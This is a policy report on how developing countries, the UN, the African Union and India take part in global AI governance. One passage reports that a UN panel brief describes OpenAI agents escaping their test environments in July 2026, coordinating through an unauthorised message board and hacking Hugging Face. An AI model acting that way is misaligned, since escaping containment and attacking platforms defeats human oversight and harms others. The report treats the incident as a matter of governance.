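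Podar and colleagues address both safety and present harms. Their five objectives include work on language bias and the UN's development goals, as well as AI safety institutes in developing countries and a global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. They want safety institutes in rich countries to prepare emergency help for the governments most vulnerable to AI crises, and to share safety evaluations with governments in the South before AI systems are deployed there.

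None of the five objectives concerns extinction or superintelligence, so the document shows demand for work on severe risks rather than support for everything discussed at Bletchley. That demand is consistent with the UN advisory body's survey, in which experts outside the West also worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI.

Including every country in the summits would not resolve the objection about their agenda. According to Velasco and colleagues, each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The agenda broadened between Seoul and Paris, and attendance was due to grow, but France chose both the agenda and the guests, so wider attendance may not explain the broader agenda. India emphasised AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits when it hosted. A developing country probably gains more influence over the agenda by hosting one summit than by attending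 several.

### Development

A safety rule typically sets conditions for building or selling models above a certain level. The leading countries built such models, often before any conditions applied, and their companies can afford to comply. A country trying to catch up must pay compliance costs that the leaders avoided. Critics who raise the development objection argue that the rule therefore protects the leaders' position, even if the people who wrote it care only about safety.

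China comes closest of any government to making this argument. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is based on the equality of all countries in both developing and governing AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Many saw the initiative as a response to Western efforts to counter China's position in AI. China is poorly placed to speak for latecomers, though, because only the United States has more AI computing power. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also cites Howard, who argued in 2023 that regulating frontier models would centralise power.

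Defenders answer that rules can apply only to the most powerful models. Training those models takes enormous computation, so a government can set a compute threshold that exempts most companies. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when legislators proposed it.

A fixed threshold covers more developers as computing power spreads. India's public pool of about 18,000 processors could pass 10^25 operations in under three weeks if all of them were Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. The pool contains a mix of chips, so it would take longer, but the threshold is within India's reach. A model that passes it is still legal in Europe, but a newcomer would face paperwork and testing duties that OpenAI did not have when it began.

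The summits could not have locked in anyone's lead, because none of their commitments was binding and the Bletchley governments recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Those governments placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems, which at the time meant companies in rich countries and China. They offered latecomers little. They "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but the declaration includes no money or timetable. The development objection is therefore mostly a prediction about binding rules that governments have not yet written.

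The companies' role in the summits makes the prediction more plausible. Half of the 40 industry and related organisations invited to Bletchley had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Velasco and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to bring the leading AI labs into Track 1. The labs know things about their models that governments do not, but they have an interest in rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. China's initiative avoids this problem on paper by treating only states as participants.

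Full membership would not remove the objection, because 193 governments could still adopt a treaty whose thresholds favour those already in the lead. But developing countries would at least have the votes to ask for something in return, such as access to computing power or thresholds that rise over time.

### Effectiveness

Chesterman considers effectiveness perhaps the strongest reason to include more countries. AI crosses borders easily, and companies can move to places with weaker rules. Governments that never accepted a rule have little reason to enforce it. An agreement among a few states will therefore not fully contain AI, much as it would fail to stop a pandemic. Chesterman is not a neutral judge, because he was principal researcher for the UN advisory body, which recommended wider participation. But the argument doesn't depend on his position.

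Podar and colleagues compare a weakly regulated country to a hole in a bucket. They cite the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, which led governments to negotiate the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. They also cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, when products contaminated with melamine affected the health of more than 300,000 children and 24 countries imposed bans.

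Both cases are weak arguments for universal rules on training frontier models. Almost any country can receive toxic waste, but few have enough chips to train a frontier model, so a company that wants to escape American rules has few places to go. The milk scandal began with poor regulation in the producing country, and other governments protected their people with their own bans. The scandal is at least as good an argument for strict rules in the countries where developers are based as it is for universal rules.

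The comparison works better for the use of AI than for training. A criminal group can run an open-weight model in any country where it can get the hardware, and a company can sell a badly tested medical system wherever no regulator checks it. Rules on training would also become easier to evade if many more countries acquired large clusters. Defenders of small groups are therefore right about training for now, but the critics are right about use and may later be right about training too.

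A country that helps negotiate an agreement may still not accept it. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose continuously assessing countries' participation and linking the assessments to their international reputation, partly to discourage them from withdrawing from agreements. That might influence a government that wants to be known for AI safety, but it probably would not have persuaded the United States or Britain to sign in Paris.

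Many governments also lack the means to enforce what they sign. Podar and colleagues give three possible reasons why countries in the South missed the summits: they weren't invited, they lacked the staff and resources to contribute, or the agenda had little to do with their concerns. An invitation addresses only the first. To address the second, they propose studying the feasibility of AI safety institutes in developing countries and starting to set them up within two years. They also suggest that organisers consult absent governments after each summit, which would cost little and show how many had wanted to come.

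Chesterman points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. Even if every country had capable regulators, they would have trouble enforcing rules on these firms. Kenya's vote can affect what governments agree to, but the US and Chinese governments would still have to make most frontier developers comply.

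## Did the Global Digital Compact give developing countries a say?

The Global Digital Compact gave developing countries a say over a non-binding text and a place in two new UN bodies that cannot make rules. They got much less than they asked for on money and technology.

The Global Digital Compact covers internet access, data and human rights online as well as AI, but not military uses. UN members adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration on international cooperation. Sweden led the talks, first with Rwanda and later with Zambia. Every UN member could negotiate the wording, which was not true of the Bletchley Declaration.

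### What the Group of 77 wanted

The Group of 77 (G77) is the main negotiating coalition of developing countries at the UN, and it usually speaks together with China. Cuba presented the group's position on AI in May 2023, in the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023). The group wanted the compact to explore norms and regulatory standards for AI, and it wanted developing countries to take an effective part in writing them. It also proposed an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technology and end "discriminatory restrictions". The statement does not define those restrictions, though American export controls on chips would fit.

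The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) recounts the history of the negotiations from one side, since the South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries. The paper describes technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential financing as old disputes between North and South that came up again.

The two sides also disagreed about who should govern. Developed countries favoured a "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. Developing countries wanted governments to lead, with the UN at the centre. Developed countries strongly resisted new UN bodies, including those the UN advisory body had recommended, because they expected duplication.

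### How the AI text changed

The negotiations started from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* "zero draft" of 1 April 2024. Members adopted the final text, also titled *Global Digital Compact*, that September.

| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | The Secretary-General sets up a global AI fund, with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | The Secretary-General develops "innovative voluntary financing options" for the Assembly to consider |
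| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no timetable and no mention of early warning |
| Dialogue | Annual, for experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes or similar offices | For governments and all relevant stakeholders, alongside existing UN meetings |
| The UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Important" |
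| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" in one of three references | "On mutually agreed terms" in all four references |
| Review of the compact | A high-level meeting every two years | One high-level meeting, in the Assembly's 2027–28 session |

The fund was the biggest loss for developing countries. The drafts do not show who asked for each change, but rich states are the most likely to have objected to it because they would have been the main donors.

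The wording on technology transfer, "mutually agreed terms", also went against the G77. It allows the owner of a technology to set a price or refuse to share it, which falls well short of preferential access. The European Union took the same position in its comments on a draft for the UN's 2025 review of its information-society agreements, describing the transfer as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms".

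The final version of the dialogue was better for most developing countries than the zero draft. The zero draft named AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices" as the government participants, when few developing countries had one. It would also have had the dialogue promote standards from the AI safety summits, though developing countries had no part in writing most of those standards. The final version invites governments without specifying which office should take part.

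Members also added a call for "the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in AI governance. The compact's opening principles now say that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact*, a commentary published before adoption, complained that the negotiators had not matched such ambitions with economic commitments. That is still true of the final text, which sets no target for reducing concentration.

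One change in the principles favoured the multi-stakeholder side. The April text called the "equitable participation of all states and people" the cornerstone of the compact. By the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, the wording had changed to the "inclusive participation of all states and other stakeholders", which remained in the final version.

The AI section commits members to two definite actions, establishing the scientific panel and starting the dialogue. On most other subjects, they promise to promote, encourage or help. For example, they encourage partnerships that widen access to open models, training data and computing power, and call on standards organisations to work together. The section does not limit what companies may build or oblige rich states to pay.

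The compact is modest, but the South Centre reports that within months of its adoption, some governments were uncomfortable repeating its language in other UN resolutions.

### Russia's amendment

In the last months of the talks, the chairs used a silence procedure, under which a draft counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Surasky (2024) names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as objectors to a late draft. Among other things, they wanted the text to address technology companies' respect for national laws and a ban on "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's phrase for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. Surasky suspected that the sanctions demand was a tactic to weaken the process.

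On the day the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN shall not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from the UN Charter. The sponsors also wanted talks between governments to take precedence, according to the United Nations. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and Mexico supported the motion.

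The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it. China, Algeria, Cuba, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and ten others abstained. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reports the same numbers as a vote on the amendment itself, but the Naumann Foundation, TASS and ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* describe a vote on whether to consider it. Members then adopted the Pact without a vote, according to the UN's record of the General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

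This is good evidence that African governments wanted the whole package to pass, but it is weak evidence of their views on AI. Russia's emphasis on talks between governments was close to what developing countries had wanted in the compact. The African Group presumably thought it would lose more than it gained by reopening the text.

### The scientific panel

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work, and Kenya negotiated for the G77 for eight months. One issue was who would choose the panel's members. An early draft, which the United Nations (2025) dates to June, required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The draft of 17 July (United Nations, 2025) left that out and had him take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries".

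The UN General Assembly adopted the final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. One of the panel's two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The G77 joined the consensus with some irritation. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), Iraq warned other governments not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities. The first priority was capacity building, meaning help with skills, computing power, data and institutions, followed by a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. These seem to be points on which the group had not got all it wanted.

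More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres proposed a list. The Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 members not voting. The United States cast one of the two opposing votes.

Africa has eight seats on the panel, a slightly larger share than its six out of 39 on the advisory body. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists experts from Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Uganda and Pakistan. The United States and Germany have two each. The panel chose Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as its co-chairs. By nationality, the panel is much more balanced than the groups that met at Bletchley or Seoul.

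The panel published its preliminary report five days before the Geneva meeting. In September it published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the brief describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

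The brief shows that the panel is willing to work on loss of control as well as inequality. It also partly fills the early-warning role that negotiators had removed from the zero draft and that the South Centre (2024) had called timely. But the brief appeared about two months after the attack, so it served more to explain the attack to governments than to warn them. The panel can publish between annual reports, but its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no power to inspect companies.

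### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The plan combined speeches by ministers, a presentation of the panel's report, and discussions that included companies and civil society. The co-chairs proposed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight.

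Under the resolution, the meeting's outcome is a summary written by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, so it can include a country's concerns without any other country having agreed to act on them. This is presumably why the G77 had pressed for a clear outcome.

Uruguay spoke for the group. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests:

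- make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, supporting institutions and universities as well as training courses
- put the voluntary financing options into operation
- use the dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help, as well as to exchange views
- make the panel, the dialogue and the rest of the UN work together

The group thought the panel's preliminary report confirmed what developing countries had been saying about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The group also supported human oversight and safe AI, but insisted that such principles come with practical help. Its statement does not mention loss of control or any limit on frontier models, although both would affect the group's members.

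In May 2026 the G77 asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", reviving the 2023 demand that the compact had not met. Two months later, in Geneva, it asked for technology transfer without specifying the terms. The milder wording may have been tact at an opening session, and one speech is not enough to show that the group had given up the demand.

Civil-society groups were blunter. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance released their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) three days before the meeting. The Third World Network explains that the two are networks of groups from developing countries that work on digital rights. The two networks argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because it gives powerful companies impunity, and that the many AI summits have failed to deal with this.

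They wanted the dialogue to end "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South. They also wanted it to hold companies to account, design fairer rules for data and invest in public computing power. Finally, they wanted to apply a principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer ones have more. Applied to AI, this principle could justify stricter obligations for the leading countries and payments to the others.

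According to the statement, a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership suggest a lower share, though the two measures are not the same. The networks count Chinese companies among those that dominate AI, whereas the G77 delivers its statements jointly with China.

Holding the meeting in Geneva was a barrier for some participants. In a May 2026 brief, the South Centre cited logistical and visa problems with the first two venues, Geneva and New York, and proposed that developing countries host the dialogue from the third meeting on.

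### The money

In the compact, member states asked Secretary-General Guterres for financing options, which he delivered in a July 2025 report (A/79/966). He included a global fund for AI, which the advisory body had recommended and the compact's negotiators had cut. The fund would help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, computing power, data and models, alongside a national AI strategy.

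In Delhi in February 2026, he called for a $3 billion fund. That is 30 times the launch target in the zero draft, and would cover three to nine years of spending at the level the advisory body had estimated.

The fund is still small compared with the cost of AI infrastructure. The South Centre cites industry estimates that building a data centre in Asia-Pacific costs at least $5–6 million per megawatt. At that price, the whole fund would pay for 500 to 600 megawatts, or 2–3% of the capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025. Such estimates usually leave out the chips, and building in Africa can cost 10–20% more per megawatt than the world average. The money would go much further on training, data and rented computing time, which may be a better use of it.

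The fund does not seem to have attracted money yet. Five months after Guterres's call, the G77 was still asking governments to make the financing options operational. According to the United Nations, donors pledged $1.05 billion in the days before the September 2024 summit, but those pledges were for digital inclusion in general and came before any AI fund existed.

### The American objection

The United States let both the compact and the 2025 resolution pass without calling a vote, but in February 2026 it voted against the panel's members. Its delegate told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. She also called the selection "nontransparent". In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift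 toward global governance".

The first complaint is wrong about the existing bodies. The panel writes assessments and the dialogue hosts discussions, so the United States cedes no authority to either. The panel does include experts from Russia and Iran, but all 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

Kratsios's point about drift is harder to dismiss. UN bodies acquire new tasks, and the advisory body had said it might reconsider an international AI agency if the risks grew. In a universal organisation, authoritarian governments would vote on any such agency's mandate, so a government that objects to that has a reason to resist early.

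In criticizing the selection, the United States, like the G77, wanted governments to have more insight into how the UN picked the names. But the G77 hoped to strengthen the panel's ties to governments, while the United States did not want the panel.

The case for the UN is that no other body can offer a forum where every affected country takes part. The G77 argued in Geneva that AI governance cannot succeed if only the countries with the greatest technological capabilities shape it. This is a strong argument about legitimacy, but it does not resolve the American refusal. Most frontier developers are American, and rules that the US government rejects will not apply to them unless other governments make compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

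### What a seat is worth

States in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have 141 of the UN General Assembly's 193 votes. If they agreed, they could pass almost any resolution on AI, but they could not force the United States or Europe to contribute to a fund, or Nvidia to sell chips at a discount. Negotiators of the compact therefore looked for a text that everyone would accept, which gave potential donors a lot of influence over the passages on money.

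The seat is more useful as a source of information, because every government now gets the same assessments from the panel. Some commentators compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That comparison overstates the AI panel's influence, because the climate panel's findings feed into negotiations under a binding treaty and the UN has no such treaty on AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* warns that even climate accords have faltered for lack of accountability and enforcement.

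Developing countries can also use the seat to change what governments discuss. The dialogue has a theme devoted to the AI divide, whereas Bletchley's agenda for further work covered only frontier risk. Developing countries have been less successful at securing commitments. Members will review the compact in 2027–28, which gives the G77 a chance to ask for a target amount and a deadline for the fund, but contributions would still be voluntary.

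## What does the African Union ask for?

The African Union (AU), which includes every African member of the UN, asks for three things on AI: a common African voice in global bodies, computing power and data under African control, and safeguards for people exposed to systems built abroad. It can agree on a common voice without outside permission, and its members can write most of the safeguards into their own laws. Computing power is harder to get because it requires foreign chips and a lot of money, and as of April 2026 the AU had not yet set up its AI fund.

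### Where the demands come from

The main source for the African Union's position is its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the AU's Executive Council, usually made up of foreign ministers, adopted in Accra in July 2024. The strategy covers 15 areas of action, from farming and schools to global governance, and runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance frameworks, writing national strategies and raising money. The AU will review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028. The strategy does not bind member states, which decide how much of it to turn into national policy.

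The AU's Peace and Security Council, a 15-member body that deals with conflicts, held sessions on AI in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. Its communiqués are mostly about war, elections and disinformation, but they also include some of the AU's clearest statements on who should make the rules for AI.

The third source is the declaration that ministers and officials from 52 African states signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The AU also signed it but did not run the meeting. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) names the hosts as Rwanda's technology ministry and C4IR Rwanda, a technology policy centre, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania did not sign. The Congolese government was then accusing Rwanda of backing rebels in eastern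 Congo, which may explain why it did not sign.

### A common voice

In the strategy, the African Union complains that governments discuss AI in forums "hosted mainly by developed countries", where Africa has little presence. It wants African countries to have a larger part in "the decisions that might affect millions on the continent".

The African Union (AU) gives mostly practical reasons for Africa's absence from AI governance forums. Travel to rich countries is expensive, African officials often do not hear about the meetings, and few of them can follow the technical discussions. The AU also mentions the brain drain, since African experts are prominent in these forums. It does not say that African countries were refused invitations. This fits the view that the UN's count of 118 countries measured absence rather than exclusion, although hosts who chose expensive cities share some of the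 blame.

The AU objects more to who takes part in the AI summits than to their outcomes. Most of the 52 Kigali signatories had not signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they called the outcomes of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris "foundational".

The AU can carry out most of the remedies itself. Under the strategy, the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, would coordinate African delegations and hold workshops to agree on positions before major meetings. The AU also plans to train diplomats, encourage members to host global events and use its seat in the G20.

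The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* called for the "urgent development of a Global Compact on Artificial Intelligence". It also requested a Common African Position, a text that African governments agree on and then defend together. Three months later, the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider digital agreement with one section on AI, which was less than the Council had asked for.

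African governments can act together at the UN, as they did when they blocked debate on Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future. But in that case they were defending a finished text, which is easier than agreeing on what an AI rule should require.

Africa now also has more seats in advisory bodies. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) describes a 40-member commission that the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched in July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair, and the members include an AU commissioner and ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Africa has the largest group of policymakers of any region. The commission's job is to identify practical ways forward, not to make rules. The ITU's earlier commission on broadband issued more than 70 recommendations over 15 years, but only 36% of people in Africa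 use the internet.

### Computing power and data

Between 2024 and 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council moved from asking for access to AI to asking for control over it. In June 2024, it wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI products and services. In its *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, it emphasised the need for Africa "to shape and control its AI technology" and to have sovereignty over "the entire AI ecosystem". The American cut-off of June 2026 cannot have prompted this, because it came two months later.

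In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) describe the Council's first session on AI as techno-optimist and its latest as the start of a more realistic approach. They work at Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the Council. Their contrast is a little too sharp, because in 2024 the Council was already asking for protection against AI-generated false information, and in 2026 it still wanted AI tools in the AU's early-warning system for conflicts.

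The Kigali signatories promised the following:

- "sovereign" computing infrastructure serving every region of Africa
- regional data centres linked by a fast network
- affordable computing for universities and start-ups
- shared African datasets and open AI models
- an "Africa-first" approach when governments buy AI
- a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money

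African governments can change their procurement and data rules without outside help, but they cannot control the entire AI ecosystem while a few foreign companies dominate chipmaking. A more realistic aim is a narrower kind of sovereign AI, which a country can run without continuing permission from a foreign firm or government. African-owned data centres running open-weight models would come close, although their owners would still have to import the chips.

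Electricity and water are also limits. Dersso and Habu point out that nearly half of Africa's people have no electricity, and that data centres also need water in places already short of it.

The Council also wants industrial policies that support technology transfer, disclosure of source code and data localisation (keeping data in the country or region where it was collected). A foreign developer can refuse to disclose its code, and the code alone would not be enough to run the model, which also requires the trained parameters.

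The AU's strategy encourages member states to share data with each other, since many of them have too little to train useful models alone. Governments could impose data localisation immediately, but sharing would become harder if each state kept its data at home. A common African rule would avoid this problem, though the Kigali signatories promised only to "promote" cooperation on data flows.

The AU and its members disagree more about who should pay for computing power than about computing power itself. According to the strategy, African AI should depend mainly on African governments and companies so that it remains sovereign. The strategy also calls for development partners to support datasets, computing and skills, but its section on raising money does not specify an amount.

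### Safeguards against systems built abroad

The AU worries that AI from outside the continent could weaken national sovereignty and civil liberties. Its strategy also lists the risks of biased systems, unlawful surveillance, election manipulation, lost jobs and the dominance of English in generative AI.

Much of what the African Union proposes would work even if every AI company were foreign. Governments would set standards for the AI systems they buy and publish registers of the systems in use that list any incidents and explain how to complain. Independent national bodies would enforce the rules and offer redress. A health ministry can refuse to buy a diagnostic system that has not been tested on local patients, wherever the developer is based, but it has much less control over a chatbot that people use on their phones.

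The strategy also proposes an independent regional ethics board. Research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies would apply to it for review. This is the closest the AU comes to controlling how developers build advanced AI, but the board could not make a company in the United States or China apply.

Binding African rules would take time. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in June 2023. A year later, the Peace and Security Council was still appealing to governments to ratify it. In March 2025, the Council called for an African Charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the charter takes as long as the Malabo Convention did, it will come into force in the mid-2030s, so national procurement rules are the quicker option.

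### Foreign templates and severe risks

The complaint that the AU's strategy copies foreign templates has some basis. The strategy names the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and British AI regulation as examples of good practice in regulation. The Canadian act was a bill that died in January 2025, and Britain has no general AI law. The strategy's list of AI threats to digital systems, politics and physical security comes from a British government paper. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) thanked UNESCO for technical and financial support, but the final version mentions only the technical support.

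Supporters of the strategy can reply that UNESCO's ethics recommendation is not simply a Western text, because UNESCO's members adopted it unanimously. The strategy's contributors included AU agencies, African regional blocs and a working group of African officials. Some of the strategy's ideas also have African origins. In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for humans to keep control over AI and for governments to make this a human-rights principle.

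Borrowing a list of cyber threats does little harm, but European regulation could be a greater burden on a country with few people to enforce it. The AU says it will develop models that members can adapt, which is sensible if it has the staff to do so.

The strategy says little about severe risks. Its section on safety mainly covers keeping attackers out, preventing data breaches and limiting disinformation, with a short passage on military AI. One recommendation is for the AU Commission to lead African participation in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The actions listed under it are meetings, training and coordination, and none concerns loss of control or limits on frontier models. The Council's 2026 communiqué supports "meaningful human control" but does not mention superintelligence.

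Dersso and Habu want the Council to give more weight to risks that are closer at hand. They name autonomous weapons and drones, which are already widely used in African conflicts, as well as facial recognition, job losses among a young population and environmental harm from data centres. Their criticism applies more to the Council than to the AU as a whole, because the AU's strategy discusses jobs, water and surveillance.

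The AU's priorities are also typical of governments. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) summarises more than 1,500 written submissions to the Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments that put capacity first may still care about severe risks, since a ministry needs AI specialists to judge how serious those risks are.

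### Differences among African states

African governments have joined different groups. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya also joined the network of safety institutes. Ten African states signed the agreement that founded WAICO. At least 41 of the 54 African states signed neither the declaration nor the WAICO agreement.

South Africa raised AI during its G20 presidency in 2025, through a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. South Africa is the only African country with its own G20 seat. The others depend on the AU's seat, so a common position is more valuable to them than to South Africa.

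Ethiopia and Rwanda both have leading roles. In February 2026 the AU named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health. Two months later his foreign minister chaired the Peace and Security Council's session on AI, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board of Smart Africa, a digital alliance whose board includes 42 African heads of state. The board formally established an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to a press release on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

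The two efforts are linked because the AU Commission co-chairs the Smart Africa committee that oversees the new council. But the AU also has its own AI advisory group on peace and security, and its strategy calls for an advisory board, an ethics board and a centre for AI safety. The Kigali signatories also endorsed an African scientific panel. Dersso and Habu warn that so many initiatives could leave the AU with fragmented policies.

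Governments also emphasise different needs. Algeria wants one integrated framework for governing AI across the continent, according to Algeria Press Service's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security* reports that Morocco has asked for African systems that can detect and respond to information manipulation. These aims are compatible, but Algeria's requires governments to accept common rules, while Morocco's mostly requires money and staff.

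### Results so far

The AU has been better at creating bodies than at raising money or finishing texts.

| Promise | First made | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory group on AI, peace and security | June 2024 | At work by April 2026, with a policy brief in progress |
| Africa AI Council | April 2025 | Established in November 2025 |
| Common African Position | June 2024 | Unfinished in April 2026 |
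| Africa AI Fund, $60 billion | April 2025 | No contributors named in the declaration; the Council was still asking for an African AI fund in April 2026 |
| Computing infrastructure in every region | April 2025 | The Council was calling for investment in April 2026 and named no new cluster |
| National AI strategies | July 2024, when six countries had one | Kenya added one in March 2025; the Council was asking for more in April 2026 |

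The six countries with their own AI strategies in 2024 were Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Others were working on one or covered AI in broader technology plans, so Kenya's is probably not the only strategy added since then.

The declaration announces the $60 billion but does not budget for it. It gives no deadline and does not divide the cost between governments, companies and donors. The amount is 20 times the fund that Guterres proposed for the whole world. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* praises the declaration's ambition but calls the document "very, very fluffy in parts". A year later, the Council asked the AU Commission to speed up an African AI fund but did not mention the $60 billion, so it may have had a smaller fund in mind.

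In July 2026, the UN did not yet have an AI fund to fill the gap. The president of the General Assembly expected none before September and thought it too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

The lack of a common position is harder to excuse, because adopting one depends mainly on African governments and costs little. The Council first asked for it in June 2024, repeated the request in March 2025 and was still asking less than 12 weeks before the Global Dialogue opened. African governments probably did not take an agreed text to Geneva. Senegal co-chaired the session on gaps between countries, and Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026) describes Senegal's minister presenting the country's own digital programme. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, the year the AU is also due to review its strategy.

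## What does India want, and does it speak for other developing countries?

India wants affordable access to chips, data and models, light regulation for its AI companies, and a place among the countries that make the rules. Other developing countries want much of the same, especially access. But they have not asked India to represent them, and India already has a G20 seat, its own model developers and a market that foreign companies compete to enter.

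### The declaration of 2023 and the guidelines of 2025

India first set out its position in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group made up largely of rich countries. It hosted the group's meeting in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Ministers from 29 members adopted a declaration there, Outlook Business (2023) reported. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) supports India's plan to use its coming year as chair for projects on "equitable access to critical resources" for AI research, such as computing power, datasets and software. It also commits members to seeking more low- and middle-income countries to join.

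Both promises had conditions. Any sharing had to respect intellectual property, and new members had to hold the group's values, which are partly those of the OECD's AI principles. India's minister told reporters that the declaration would help bring AI to the Global South, though the declaration does not use that term.

In 2024, again in New Delhi, GPAI announced a partnership that would bring its members and the OECD's together "on equal footing" (GPAI, 2024). This improved India's position in an organisation of rich countries. Countries outside both groups, including most of Africa, gained no seat.

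At home, India has chosen light regulation. In July 2025 the electronics and IT ministry set up a committee to write the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which came out that November. The committee adapted the guidelines' seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", means that responsible innovation should come before caution, all else being equal. Just before the Delhi summit, the government's Press Information Bureau highlighted this priority in its summary, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

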